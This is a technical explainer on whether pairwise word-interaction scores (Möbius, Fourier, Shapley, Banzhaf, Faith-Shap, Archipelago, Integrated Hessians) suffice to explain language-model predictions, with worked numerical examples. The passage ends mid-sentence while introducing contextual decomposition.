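# Can pairwise word interactions explain the higher-order effects that language models learn?

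## Explaining a prediction by single words, pairs and larger groups

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict words. With further training, it can also sort texts, for instance film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Each prediction comes from a chain of arithmetic too long for anyone to follow by reading it, so many explanation methods instead try to identify which input words made the difference to a particular output. Some methods score each word, others also score each pair of words, and a few go on to triples and larger groups. Researchers disagree about how large the groups need to be. Some hold that pairs are enough, some prefer whole phrases, some think that models depend on groups of three or more words, and some would set no size limit and keep only the few groups that affect the prediction most.

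Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. A sentiment classifier correctly rates it as positive. Single-word attribution, which gives one score to each word and none to groups of words, then gives positive scores to "never" and "fails". These scores cannot show that neither word is praise by itself and that the praise comes from the double negative they form together. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, make the more general point that single-word scores lump interactions together, so a reader who sees a large score cannot tell whether it came from the word alone or from its combination with other words.

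### Masking and the value function

Nearly all of these methods rely on masking, which means replacing or deleting chosen words to see how the model's output changes. Masking is also called ablation, as in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language account of the SPEX work. With "never" masked, the model receives "Her acting ____ fails to impress", where the gap is a neutral placeholder. Kang and colleagues report that this change turns the score from positive to negative. Each of the sentence's six words can be kept or masked, so there are 2^6 = 64 versions, from the full sentence to six placeholders.

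Comparing the versions requires expressing the model's output for each as a single number. The value function v(S) is that number when only the words in the set S remain. (In the SPEX paper, S is the set of masked words; *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a faster successor to that method, uses the words that stay.) For a sentiment classifier, the number is usually the raw score for the class "positive", before the classifier converts its scores into probabilities. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues measure how probable the model's original answer is after masking. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability. Both the placeholder and the output scale can affect the results.

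The units can be words, tokens or whole sentences. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers often mask whole sentences in long documents. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that words are more practical units because different models split the same word differently. GPT-2 splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while LLaMA-7B reads it as one token, so a pair for GPT-2 would be a single unit for LLaMA-7B.

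### What two words do together

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the other four words stay masked throughout, so that only "never" and "fails" vary, and suppose that

v(none) = 0, v(never) = −1, v(fails) = −2, v(both) = +2.

Alone, each word lowers the score. If their effects simply added up, the two together would give −3, but the model's output is +2. The gap is the interaction, the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for:

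v(both) − v(never) − v(fails) + v(none) = 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5.

The same four numbers show how a single-word method can give "fails" a positive value. Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 4, from −2 to +2, when "fails" is present, for an average change of +1.5. For "fails" the two changes are −2 and +3, and the average is +0.5. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that underlies the popular method SHAP, averages a word's effect in this way over every combination of the other words. Both words get positive Shapley values, although each lowers the score on its own, because the rule splits their interaction of 5 evenly between them.

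### Groups of any size

The subtraction extends to groups of any size. For a set of words S, the Möbius coefficient a(S) is a signed sum of v over all the subsets T of S, the empty set and S itself among them:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every T inside S.

Here |S| is the number of words in S. A subset's term is added if the subset lacks an even number of the group's words and subtracted if it lacks an odd number. In the invented example, a(none) = 0, a(never) = −1, a(fails) = −2 and a(both) = 5. The coefficient measures the effect that appears only when every word of the group is present, so some papers call it an AND interaction. In game theory it is called the Harsanyi dividend.

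Adding the coefficients back up returns the model's output exactly:

v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over every T inside S.

For the two words this is 0 − 1 − 2 + 5 = 2, as it should be. To prove the general case, we replace each a(T) by its definition and collect the terms for one subset R. If R is smaller than S, then v(R) appears once for every set T that contains R and is contained in S. It has a plus sign in half of these appearances and a minus sign in the other half, so it cancels. Only v(S) remains. Qin and colleagues state the result as a theorem about all 2^n masked versions of an n-word input, and illustrate it with "He is a green hand", where "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. The pair's term contributes to the output only when both words are unmasked.

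The theorem does not guarantee that the interactions describe the model's internal logic, although both Qin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues take it to. The formula has 2^n coefficients to match 2^n outputs, so it would reproduce a table of random numbers equally well. Evidence that a small fraction of the coefficients can closely reproduce the outputs would be informative. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) relies on such a result and reports that one input usually yields between 50 and 150 interactions.

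The order of an interaction is the number of words in it: two for a pair, three for a triple. A higher-order effect is an interaction of order three or more. Written out in full, the coefficient of a triple of words i, j and k is

a(i,j,k) = v(i,j,k) − v(i,j) − v(i,k) − v(j,k) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(none).

The eight terms are easier to take in as two groups of four:

a(i,j,k) = [v(i,j,k) − v(i,k) − v(j,k) + v(k)] − [v(i,j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)].

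The first bracket is the interaction of i and j with word k present, and the second is the same interaction with k masked. So a triple's coefficient measures how much a third word changes the interaction between the other two. In the invented example, "never" and "fails" interact with strength 5 when the third word, "impress", is masked. If the strength were 7 with "impress" present, the triple's coefficient would be 2. If it stayed at 5, the coefficient would be zero and the triple would add nothing to the pair's effect, however strongly the two words interact.

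Qin and colleagues give two examples from a real model. The input is a multiple-choice question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, with "dogs" among the options. On a scale where the strongest interaction has size 1, the pair "lay" and "eggs" has an effect of 0.62, and the order-four group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" has an effect of 0.52. The group is a non-adjacent interaction, meaning that its words do not all stand next to each other, because three come from the question and one from the list of answers. These effects were measured on one input with one prompt template. When the researchers changed the template without changing its meaning, the pair's effect barely changed (0.61), but the four-word effect fell to −0.06.

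A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, 1,140 triples, and 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets in total, counting the empty set. An explanation that stops at pairs needs 211 numbers, one for each word and each pair, plus a constant for the fully masked text. A complete explanation needs one for every subset, and getting them exactly means running the model on over a million masked versions of the sentence. Explanations are therefore limited to pairs partly to save computation and partly so that a person can read them.

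### The same function in Fourier form

The terms that Möbius coefficients are attached to overlap. The term for "never fails" can be active only when the term for "never" is active too, so the two are correlated across masked sentences, and it is hard to tell how much of the variation belongs to each. Small errors also add up, because the coefficient for a group of k words is calculated from 2^k model outputs. Kang and colleagues report that this amplified noise caused an earlier algorithm for finding interactions to fail, and they switched to a different way of writing the same function.

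In the Fourier form each word i becomes a number x_i, which is −1 if the word stays and +1 if it is masked, and each group becomes the product of its words' numbers:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (product of x_i over the words i in T), summed over every group T.

The product is a parity function, equal to −1 when an odd number of the group's words remain and +1 when an even number do. The weight F(T) is the group's Fourier coefficient, which is the average, over all masked versions, of v times the group's product. Every value function has exactly one expansion of this kind, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves in general.

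The advantage is that the product of any two different terms averages zero when each word is independently kept or masked with probability 1/2. For example, multiplying the term for "never" by the term for "never fails" squares the number for "never", which gives 1 whether or not the word is masked. That leaves the number for "fails", which is −1 half the time and +1 half the time, so the product averages zero. The same happens with any two different groups, because at least one word belongs to only one of them. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) explains this for functions of +1s and −1s in general, and *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) does so for explanations that work by masking.

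In the invented two-word example, the Fourier coefficients are −0.25 for the empty group, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.25 for the pair. Because the terms are uncorrelated across the masked versions, the variance of v is the sum of the squares of the last three coefficients, about 2.19. The pair contributes 1.56 of this, so the interaction accounts for 71% of the variance. The Möbius coefficients do not directly give such a share.

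One can convert either form into the other. Kang and colleagues give the rule

a(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ F(R), summed over every group R that contains T,

which for the pair yields 4 × 1.25 = 5, as before. It follows that a function with no Fourier term above order two has no Möbius term above order two either, and the reverse also holds. The two forms agree on whether pairs suffice exactly. They can disagree about how large a given higher-order effect is.

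### Surrogates, and how to score them

A surrogate is a simple function, built from an explanation's scores, that predicts the model's output on masked sentences. For a pairwise explanation, one built only from scores for single words and for pairs, it has the form

v̂(S) = constant + the scores of the words in S + the scores of the pairs in S.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and the usual measure of it is the surrogate's R² on masked sentences:

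R² = 1 − Σ (v̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²,

with v̄ as the average output and both sums over all masked versions. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the model on every one of them. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. For long texts nobody can run all the versions, so researchers take a random sample. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 masks per text that the fitting had not touched.

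The best single-word surrogate for the invented example has a constant of −1.25 and scores of +1.5 for "never" and +0.5 for "fails".

| Words that remain | Model (invented) | Single words only | With the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −0.75 | −2 |
| never, fails | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |

The best single-word surrogate misses by 1.25 on every row, and its R², the share of the variance it explains, is 0.29. Adding the pair term raises R² to 1. The single-word surrogate gives "never" a score of +1.5, although the word's Möbius coefficient is −1. Leaving out a term that matters changes the scores of the remaining terms, because the fit adjusts them to compensate.

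An explanation's R² depends on what it was designed to do. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and the fully masked one. A surrogate that keeps the two word scores and sets the constant to v(none) = 0 is exactly right on the first and last rows of the table and off by 2.5 on the two middle rows. Its R² is −0.43, worse than guessing the average. SHAP can also have a negative R² on real texts. On film reviews of more than a thousand words, Kang and colleagues measured an average R² of −17.31 for SHAP, against 0.59 for LIME, which fits a weighted sum of words to the masked outputs. SHAP may still serve its intended purpose, but one cannot read its scores as predictions of what the model will do when words are missing.

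A typical random mask removes half the words, so a surrogate can approximate the model well on these fragments and still be inaccurate on the full sentence, whose prediction it is meant to explain.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how right an explanation seems to a reader. Pairing "never" with "fails" seems obvious to English speakers, who know what a double negative does, but that is no evidence that a given classifier treats the two words as a unit. It might have learned that "impress" is a good sign and ignore the rest. Only the model's behaviour under masking can show whether it combines the two words, and Kang and colleagues' method did recover the pair from that behaviour.

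Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods on artificial languages, where explanations can be checked against a known grammar. They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones until accuracy reached 100%, so the networks could hardly have relied on anything except the grammar. They then checked which methods gave high scores to the pairs that the grammar ties together. Some methods did so in some configurations. However, success on the artificial languages did not reliably carry over to a large model judging English sentences, which is a reason for caution about explanations of natural text when the main evidence for them is that they read well.

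More readable explanations can be less faithful to the model. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compared several surrogates for DeBERTa, a language model trained to score essays. Their inputs were measurable properties of the essay, rather than the masked words used by the surrogates above. Short summaries drawn from theories of writing reached only moderate R². A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, had the highest R² in every condition, between 0.81 and 0.95, leaving 5% to 19% of the variance in the model's scores unexplained.

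### The question for one sentence

For "Her acting never fails to impress", a surrogate limited to single words and pairs has 22 coefficients: a constant, six for the words and 15 for the pairs. A complete account of the model on this sentence has 64, and the other 42 belong to groups of three to six words. Under random masking, the R² of the best pairwise surrogate is 1 minus the share of the variance that those 42 Fourier terms carry. Kang and colleagues derive the general result that the best fit up to a given order keeps the Fourier coefficients up to that order unchanged and drops the rest. If the share is zero, the pairwise surrogate reproduces the model perfectly. If it is small, whether the surrogate is good enough depends on the use, and there is no fixed R² threshold.

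Pairwise interactions can explain a double negative such as "never fails", since it is itself a pair. They would not be enough if the effect of "never fails" on a model's prediction depended on the verb that follows. A model could plausibly learn this dependence from English, where "never fails to impress" is praise and "never fails to disappoint" is criticism.

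## The case that pairs of words are enough

Few researchers claim that pairs capture everything a language model has learned. Most who study only pairs do so as a working choice. Jumelet and Zuidema list their focus on pairs as a limitation, because linguistic structure can also involve larger groups. The choice is still common. To explain CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues scored pairs drawn from about 60 to 72 image patches and text tokens per input (*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, 2026).

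### Counting, grammar and distance

A text of n words has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of larger groups grows much faster. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. These counts affect accuracy as well as storage, because more scores are harder to estimate accurately from a limited number of masked versions. A pairwise surrogate for 100 words has 5,051 coefficients, which ordinary regression can estimate from 10,000 masked versions. Adding the triples brings the total to 166,751, far more unknowns than data points. The regression then needs an extra assumption, for instance that most of the coefficients are zero.

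Grammar gives another reason to expect pairs to matter. In a dependency analysis, a common way of describing sentence structure, every word except one attaches to a single parent word. "Her acting never fails to impress" has five such links: "Her" attaches to "acting"; "acting", "never" and "impress" attach to "fails"; and "to" attaches to "impress". Each link is a pair of words, so a table of the sentence's 15 pairs includes all five. But a dependency tree doesn't show how a model computes. A model could use all five links and still combine them in a way that no sum of pair scores reproduces.

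The table also includes pairs of words that are far apart, whereas some older methods for text score only unbroken stretches of words, as Jumelet and Zuidema point out. In *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu give an example from BERT, an early language model that they used to classify film reviews. In a review that called a film "lousy", that word interacted with the prefix "un" several words later.

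### Whether readers can use pair scores

The scores for every pair of words in a short sentence fit on a page, as a grid or as arcs drawn between the words. Scores for triples would need a three-dimensional grid or a long list. This is a reasonable argument for pairs, but no published study seems to have tested whether readers can use word-pair scores for a text. The closest evidence is from studies of other kinds of explanation, and it is mixed.

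In a study from *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), participants saw explanations of an image classifier and then tried to predict its decisions. They predicted more accurately when the explanations included pairwise terms. But each pair shows two features, so the gain might have come from seeing more features rather than from seeing them paired. To address this, the researchers varied the length of the explanations in a follow-up study.

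*EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, found that only a few participants could correctly read heatmaps of two features at a time, such as age and body weight in a prediction of diabetes. Participants also wanted the system to point out which pairs deserved attention, which suggests that most readers don't need a complete table of pairs.

For text, the closest study is *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), whose explanations consist of sets of features rather than pair scores. Twenty researchers and postgraduates in AI and related fields rated explanations from 1 to 5. The study's researchers concluded from the results that it is harder to give understandable explanations of text classifiers than of tabular-data classifiers. The ratings measure the experts' opinions of the explanations, not whether anyone could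 use them to predict what a classifier would do.

Even a correct pair score can confuse a reader. Suppose that "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 3 when they appear alone, and lower it by 4 when they appear together. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2. It is positive because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone, but a reader who sees a positive score on "bad, awful" may well conclude that the classifier is wrong. Tsang and colleagues report scores of this kind for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie".

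### Averaging over the other words

To fill in a pair table, one has to decide which other words should be present. If the set T of other words is kept, the interaction of i and j is

Δ(i,j | T) = v(T,i,j) − v(T,i) − v(T,j) + v(T).

When T is empty, the interaction between i and j is the Möbius coefficient a(i,j). An n-word sentence has 2^(n−2) possible sets T, and the interaction can differ between them. The indices from game theory average the interaction over these sets, with weights that depend on the index.

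The Shapley interaction index is

SII(i,j) = Σ [ |T|! (n−|T|−2)! / (n−1)! ] · Δ(i,j | T), summed over every T without i and j.

The factorials are equivalent to choosing a size for T, with every size from 0 to n−2 equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size. The score also equals the Shapley value of word i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always masked. In the invented example with "never" and "fails", this gives 4 − (−1) = 5.

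The weakness of this index is that its scores do not add up to the prediction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) explain why in *Faith-Shap*. The single-word scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and the fully masked one, so the pair scores are extra. In the example, the two words' scores sum to 2, the model's output, and adding the pair's score of 5 gives 7. Scores that do add up to the difference are called efficient, and later indices restore this property in different ways.

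The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set T the same weight, 1/2^(n−2). It equals four times the pair's Fourier coefficient, so it suits random masking. It also lacks the efficiency property.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced an efficient alternative, which works through random orderings of the words. Take the ordering "impress, Her, fails, acting, never, to". For the pair "never" and "fails", find the word of the pair that comes first, here "fails", and keep the words before it, "impress" and "Her". Calculate the pair's interaction with those two words present, and average the result over all 720 orderings. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the result as a formula, which for pairs is

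STII(i,j) = (2/n) · Σ Δ(i,j | T) / C(n−1, |T|), summed over every T without i and j,

where C(n−1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n−1. Each single word simply gets v(i) − v(none), its effect when every other word is masked. In the two-word example the scores are −1, −2 and 5, and they add up to 2.

This version of the index keeps larger effects out of the single-word scores. The *Technical Note* (2020) on game-theoretic interactions explains that an effect that needs a whole group to be present contributes nothing to scores below the top order. So when the top order is two, every effect of three or more words goes into the pair scores. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the top order too heavily and leaves too little information in the lower-order scores.

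### The best-fitting pairwise surrogate

Tsai and colleagues start from a different question. If an explanation may contain only single words and pairs, which scores make it match the model most closely? They choose the scores e(S) that minimise

Σ w(T) · [ v(T) − Σ e(S) ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all masked versions T and the inner sum over every S inside T that has at most two words. The inner sum is the pairwise surrogate. It is quadratic because a pair's score counts only when two on/off variables both equal 1, that is, when their product does.

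The weights w(T) determine which versions matter most. In *Faith-Shap*, the full sentence and the fully masked one have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Any other version that keeps t of the n words has a weight proportional to

(n−1) / [ C(n,t) · t · (n−t) ].

For a six-word sentence, these weights make a version with one or five words count six times as much as a version with three. Requiring an exact match on the full sentence also removes a weakness of surrogates fitted only to random masks. When the surrogate includes only single words, the same procedure gives ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that these weights are the only ones for which a best-fitting surrogate of this kind satisfies the four standard conditions: efficiency, linearity, equal treatment of interchangeable words, and zero scores for words that never affect the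 output.

Faith-Banzhaf gives all masked versions equal weight. For pairs, its scores are the same as the Banzhaf interaction index, and its surrogate has the highest R² of any pairwise surrogate under random masking. The surrogate is not guaranteed to match the model on the full sentence, and its R² on real text can only be found by measuring it.

There is also a direct formula for the Faith-Shap scores, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, use as the basis of a faster algorithm. For a pair it simplifies to

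e(i,j) = a(i,j) + Σ [ 6 / (t(t+1)) ] · a(T), summed over every larger group T that contains i and j,

with t as the number of words in T. So a pair's score contains its own Möbius coefficient and a fraction of the coefficient of every larger group that includes both words. This makes the surrogate as accurate as a pairwise surrogate can be under these weights, but it also means that one cannot read the score as the effect of the two words alone.

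All four pair scores are weighted averages of Δ(i,j | T). For a pair in a six-word sentence, which leaves four other words, the weights are as follows.

| Other words present | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 6% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 25% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 38% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% | 25% | 23% |
| 4 | 20% | 7% | 6% | 14% |

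The indices give a pair different scores only when other words in the sentence change its interaction, which is a higher-order effect. Different scores are therefore a sign that pairs are not enough for that sentence, but it is weaker evidence that pairs are enough when the scores agree, because different weights can happen to give similar averages.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, used calculus instead of masking. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so one can move gradually from a neutral input x′ to the real input x and record how the output f changes along the way. Integrated Gradients, an earlier method for scoring single features, does this for feature i:

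IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1.

Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to its own result. It treats IG_i as the function to explain and works out how much feature j contributes to it. For two different features this gives

IH_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ,

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′) and both α and β running from 0 to 1. To score two words, one adds up the terms for all the numbers that represent them. In practice a program replaces the integrals with sums over a limited number of steps.

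The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for x and x′, but this total includes each feature's interaction with itself. Take f = x₁x₂ with a neutral input of zero. The second derivative is 1 and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so IH₁₂ and IH₂₁ add up to only half of x₁x₂, even though the function consists entirely of that pair's interaction. The self-interactions IH₁₁ and IH₂₂ make up the other half.

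Janizek and colleagues present Integrated Hessians as independent of the type of neural network, but it needs a function with curvature. Many networks use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and their outputs consist of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the method does not apply to these networks. Where it does apply, it measures what happens as words fade in gradually, so its scores are not designed to predict the model's output on masked sentences.

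### Archipelago: building larger sets out of pairs

A supporter of pairs can accept that larger groups matter and still argue that pairs are enough to find them. Archipelago, a method by Tsang and colleagues, takes this approach. It relies on the mathematical fact that if an effect depends on a whole group of features, every pair in that group also interacts in at least some setting of the other features. A search through the pairs can therefore detect signs of larger groups without testing the groups themselves.

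Archipelago checks each pair in just two settings, with all the other words present and with all of them masked. The strength of the pair is

ω(i,j) = ½ · [ Δ(i,j | all others)² + Δ(i,j | none)² ].

The method uses many model runs for several pairs, so an n-word sentence needs only n² + n + 2 runs. A 20-word sentence needs 422 runs instead of over a million. The method then keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a word, until no two sets overlap. Each final set I gets the score φ(I) = v(I) − v(none), which is its effect when all other words are masked.

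The merging step can produce a triple where the model has only pairs. Suppose that "never" and "fails" have an interaction of +5, "fails" and "impress" have an interaction of −3, and every other Möbius coefficient is zero. Then

v(never, fails) = 5, v(fails, impress) = −3, v(never, impress) = 0, v(all three) = 2.

Archipelago finds strengths of 25 for "never" and "fails", 9 for "fails" and "impress", and 0 for "never" and "impress". The two detected pairs share "fails", so they merge into one set of three words with a score of 2. But the triple's Möbius coefficient is 2 − 5 + 3 − 0 = 0. The explanation therefore shows a three-word group with no three-word effect, and its single score combines two pair effects with opposite signs. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions can overlap, and defend merging as a way to simplify the pictures.

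One of their artificial test functions has 40 features and contains two effects, each of which requires 20 particular features to have the right values. Features 11 to 20 belong to both groups. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, scoring 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the Shapley interaction index scored 0.50 and Shapley-Taylor 0.55. A random mask keeps all 20 members of a group about once in a million times, so methods that sample settings at random rarely detect the effect, whereas Archipelago always checks the full input. Tsang and colleagues built these functions around the settings that their method checks, so the comparison is not neutral. Merging would also lose the distinction between the two effects, because it would combine the overlapping groups into one set of 30 features.

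On film reviews, Archipelago's φ had a correlation of 0.836 with human judgements of how positive or negative each phrase was. Shapley-Taylor reached 0.286, Integrated Hessians 0.128 and the Shapley interaction index −0.018, all three on pairs only. Each correlation used the method's most extreme scores. Much of the gap arises because φ includes the words' individual effects, which an interaction leaves out, so two insults get a negative φ. The comparison therefore measures how plausible the scores are to people and provides little evidence about how faithful they are to the model.

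### Testing pair scores against a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema tested faithfulness more directly using the small networks trained to perfection on artificial languages. Most of their reported results come from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time. It had one layer of 20 internal units. Transformers, the type behind current language models, gave similar results.

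In the simplest language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are the same, and the remaining symbols are random. The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])()", and the researchers made incorrect strings by changing one bracket. The third consists of palindromes, in which each symbol in the first half has a matching symbol in the second. The researchers knew which pairs of symbols the rule links in each language.

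Their measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol, they rank its interactions with the other N−1 symbols from weakest to strongest, starting at 0, and divide the rank of the symbol's true partner by the highest possible rank. They then average this over all linked symbols. The result is 1 if the true partner always ranks highest and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

They also included group ablation, which scores a pair by how much the output drops when both words are masked. That drop includes each word's individual effect, so the score is not strictly an interaction. They combined the methods with several kinds of placeholder: zeros in place of a symbol's numbers, samples from correct or incorrect strings, samples chosen to fit the remaining symbols, and, for the bracket language, a bracket of the other type.

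The choice of placeholder mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In the first-two-symbols language, no method scored perfectly with zeros as placeholders, and scores ranged from 0.30 for Archipelago to 0.83 for Shapley-Taylor. With samples from correct strings, group ablation, both Shapley indices and Integrated Hessians reached 1.00, while Archipelago fell to 0.24. With samples from incorrect strings, Archipelago reached 1.00 and Integrated Hessians dropped to 0.31. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to recover the rules. Their results support this for brackets and palindromes, but on the first-two-symbols language, the simplest one, each method reached 1.00 with one kind of placeholder.

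They then tested RoBERTa, a larger language model trained further on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. They kept sentences of at most 14 tokens, short enough to calculate the Shapley indices exactly. No one knows what rules RoBERTa has learned, so they checked whether each word's interaction with its parent in a dependency analysis ranked high.

| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type | Brackets, fitting samples | CoLA, zeros | CoLA, padding token |
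|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – | – |

Zeros were a poor placeholder for brackets but one of the best for English. The highest score on CoLA, 0.757, came from group ablation with a padding token, a symbol that models use to fill empty space. With random words as placeholders, group ablation fell to chance (0.518 and 0.491 for two ways of drawing the words), while the Shapley interaction index stayed at about 0.7. Scores tended to be lower for longer sentences, with a correlation of −0.38 for group ablation. How well the pair scores matched the grammar correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's acceptability prediction.

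Scores of 0.7 and above are well over chance, so RoBERTa's strong pairs overlap with grammatical links. Jumelet and Zuidema do not settle why the match is not closer. The methods may be less faithful on English than on artificial languages, or RoBERTa may rely on dependency links less than expected. A word may also interact strongly with words other than its parent.

For the claim that pairs suffice, the test has a more basic limit. It rewards a method for ranking the right pairs first and does not ask how much of the output they explain. The bracket language shows how far apart these can be. Take the string "()[]" and an ideal classifier that outputs 1 for correct strings and 0 for all others. Masking a bracket switches its type, so the string stays correct only if the two brackets in each matching pair are both kept or both switched. With x₁ to x₄ equal to −1 for a kept bracket and +1 for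 a switched one,

v = ¼ · (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) = ¼ + ¼x₁x₂ + ¼x₃x₄ + ¼x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Only the two matching pairs have Fourier terms, so ranking pairs by strength would give a perfect result. But the four-bracket term is as large as each pair's, so the pairs account for only two-thirds of the variance. With k matching pairs, their share is k/(2^k − 1), which is about 1% for the longest strings in the experiment, with 20 brackets. A trained network's raw score may not behave like this ideal classifier, and the share could be much higher on another output scale. Still, a pairwise surrogate can miss nearly all of the variance even when the average relative rank is perfect.

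### How much the cost argument is still worth

Limiting an explanation to pairs reduces the number of scores but not, by itself, the number of model runs. Each exact Shapley-type pair score averages over every set of other words, so computing it requires running the model on all 2^n masked versions of an n-word sentence. That is 16,384 runs for the longest sentences that Jumelet and Zuidema used.

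Kim and Lee's algorithm, from January 2026, speeds up a different step, calculating exact Faith-Shap scores from a complete table of outputs. For a table with 14 features and scores up to order three, it took 25 milliseconds, while two earlier programs took about 2 and 7 seconds. With 20 features it took about 8 seconds, and the earlier programs ran out of memory or time. Kim and Lee tested it only on tabular data and put its limit at around 25 features. Filling the table would still require running the language model on every masked version of the input. Once the table exists, scoring triples takes little more time than scoring pairs, so computing time is less of a reason to stop at pairs.

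For longer texts, researchers estimate the scores from a sample of masked versions. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formulas so that each model run helps to estimate every score. For a given pair, the output counts positively if the masked version keeps both words or neither, and negatively if it keeps just one. The estimates are correct on average but can vary widely between samples.

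Thies and colleagues reduce this variation by training an ensemble of decision trees to predict the language model's output from the mask. They then calculate the trees' interaction scores exactly, which is fast even for large inputs. Errors in the trees' predictions can make these scores inaccurate, so the method includes an optional correction that applies the sampling method of Fumagalli and colleagues to those errors. Across 54 datasets, including some with language models, the approach had lower errors than earlier estimators. It also worked for inputs with more than 1,000 features. However, exact scores for checking the estimates were available only for inputs of up to 25 features, or for models such as decision trees and graph networks, whose structure makes exact scores easier to calculate. The results for very large inputs therefore do not directly establish the method's accuracy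 on long texts.

Pairs keep a clear advantage when the correction is used. Thies and colleagues show that, for Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of features and m the number of masked versions sampled. With 100 words, the bound for triples is 100 times the bound for pairs. In their experiments on tabular data, the correction made pair scores substantially more accurate as the sample grew, at least for small and medium inputs, but it could make higher-order scores worse even with large samples. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, the trees can score both pairs and larger groups from the same model runs, but the scores keep any bias the trees have.

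## The case for phrases, and the distant words that phrases miss

A pair table explains "not very good" with three scores, one for each pair of words. A reader of English would more naturally combine the words in two steps, with "very" strengthening "good" and "not" then reversing "very good" as a whole. Linguists call this compositionality, meaning that the sense of a phrase depends on its parts and how they combine. If a language model builds its predictions in a similar way, an explanation should score spans (unbroken stretches of words) and nest short spans inside longer ones to form a tree.

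A list of spans is no longer than a table of pairs. "Her acting never fails to impress" has 15 pairs of words and 15 spans of two or more words, and the two numbers match for a sentence of any length. The lists share only the five pairs of neighbouring words. The other ten pairs have gaps between their words, while the other ten spans are unbroken runs of three to six words. Span methods can therefore handle groups of any size, but only when the words are consecutive, which excludes most larger groups. Only 18 of the 1,140 triples in a 20-word sentence are spans.

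Four methods published between 2018 and 2020 implement the idea. They are now mainly of historical interest, because their developers tested them on LSTMs, BERT and other models far smaller than current language models.

### Scoring a phrase

Contextual decomposition follows a phrase through the arithmetic of an LSTM and masks nothing. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split each internal number h of the network into two parts,

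h = β + γ,

where β comes from the phrase alone and γ from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. An LSTM often multiplies its internal numbers together, and each product expands into four terms:

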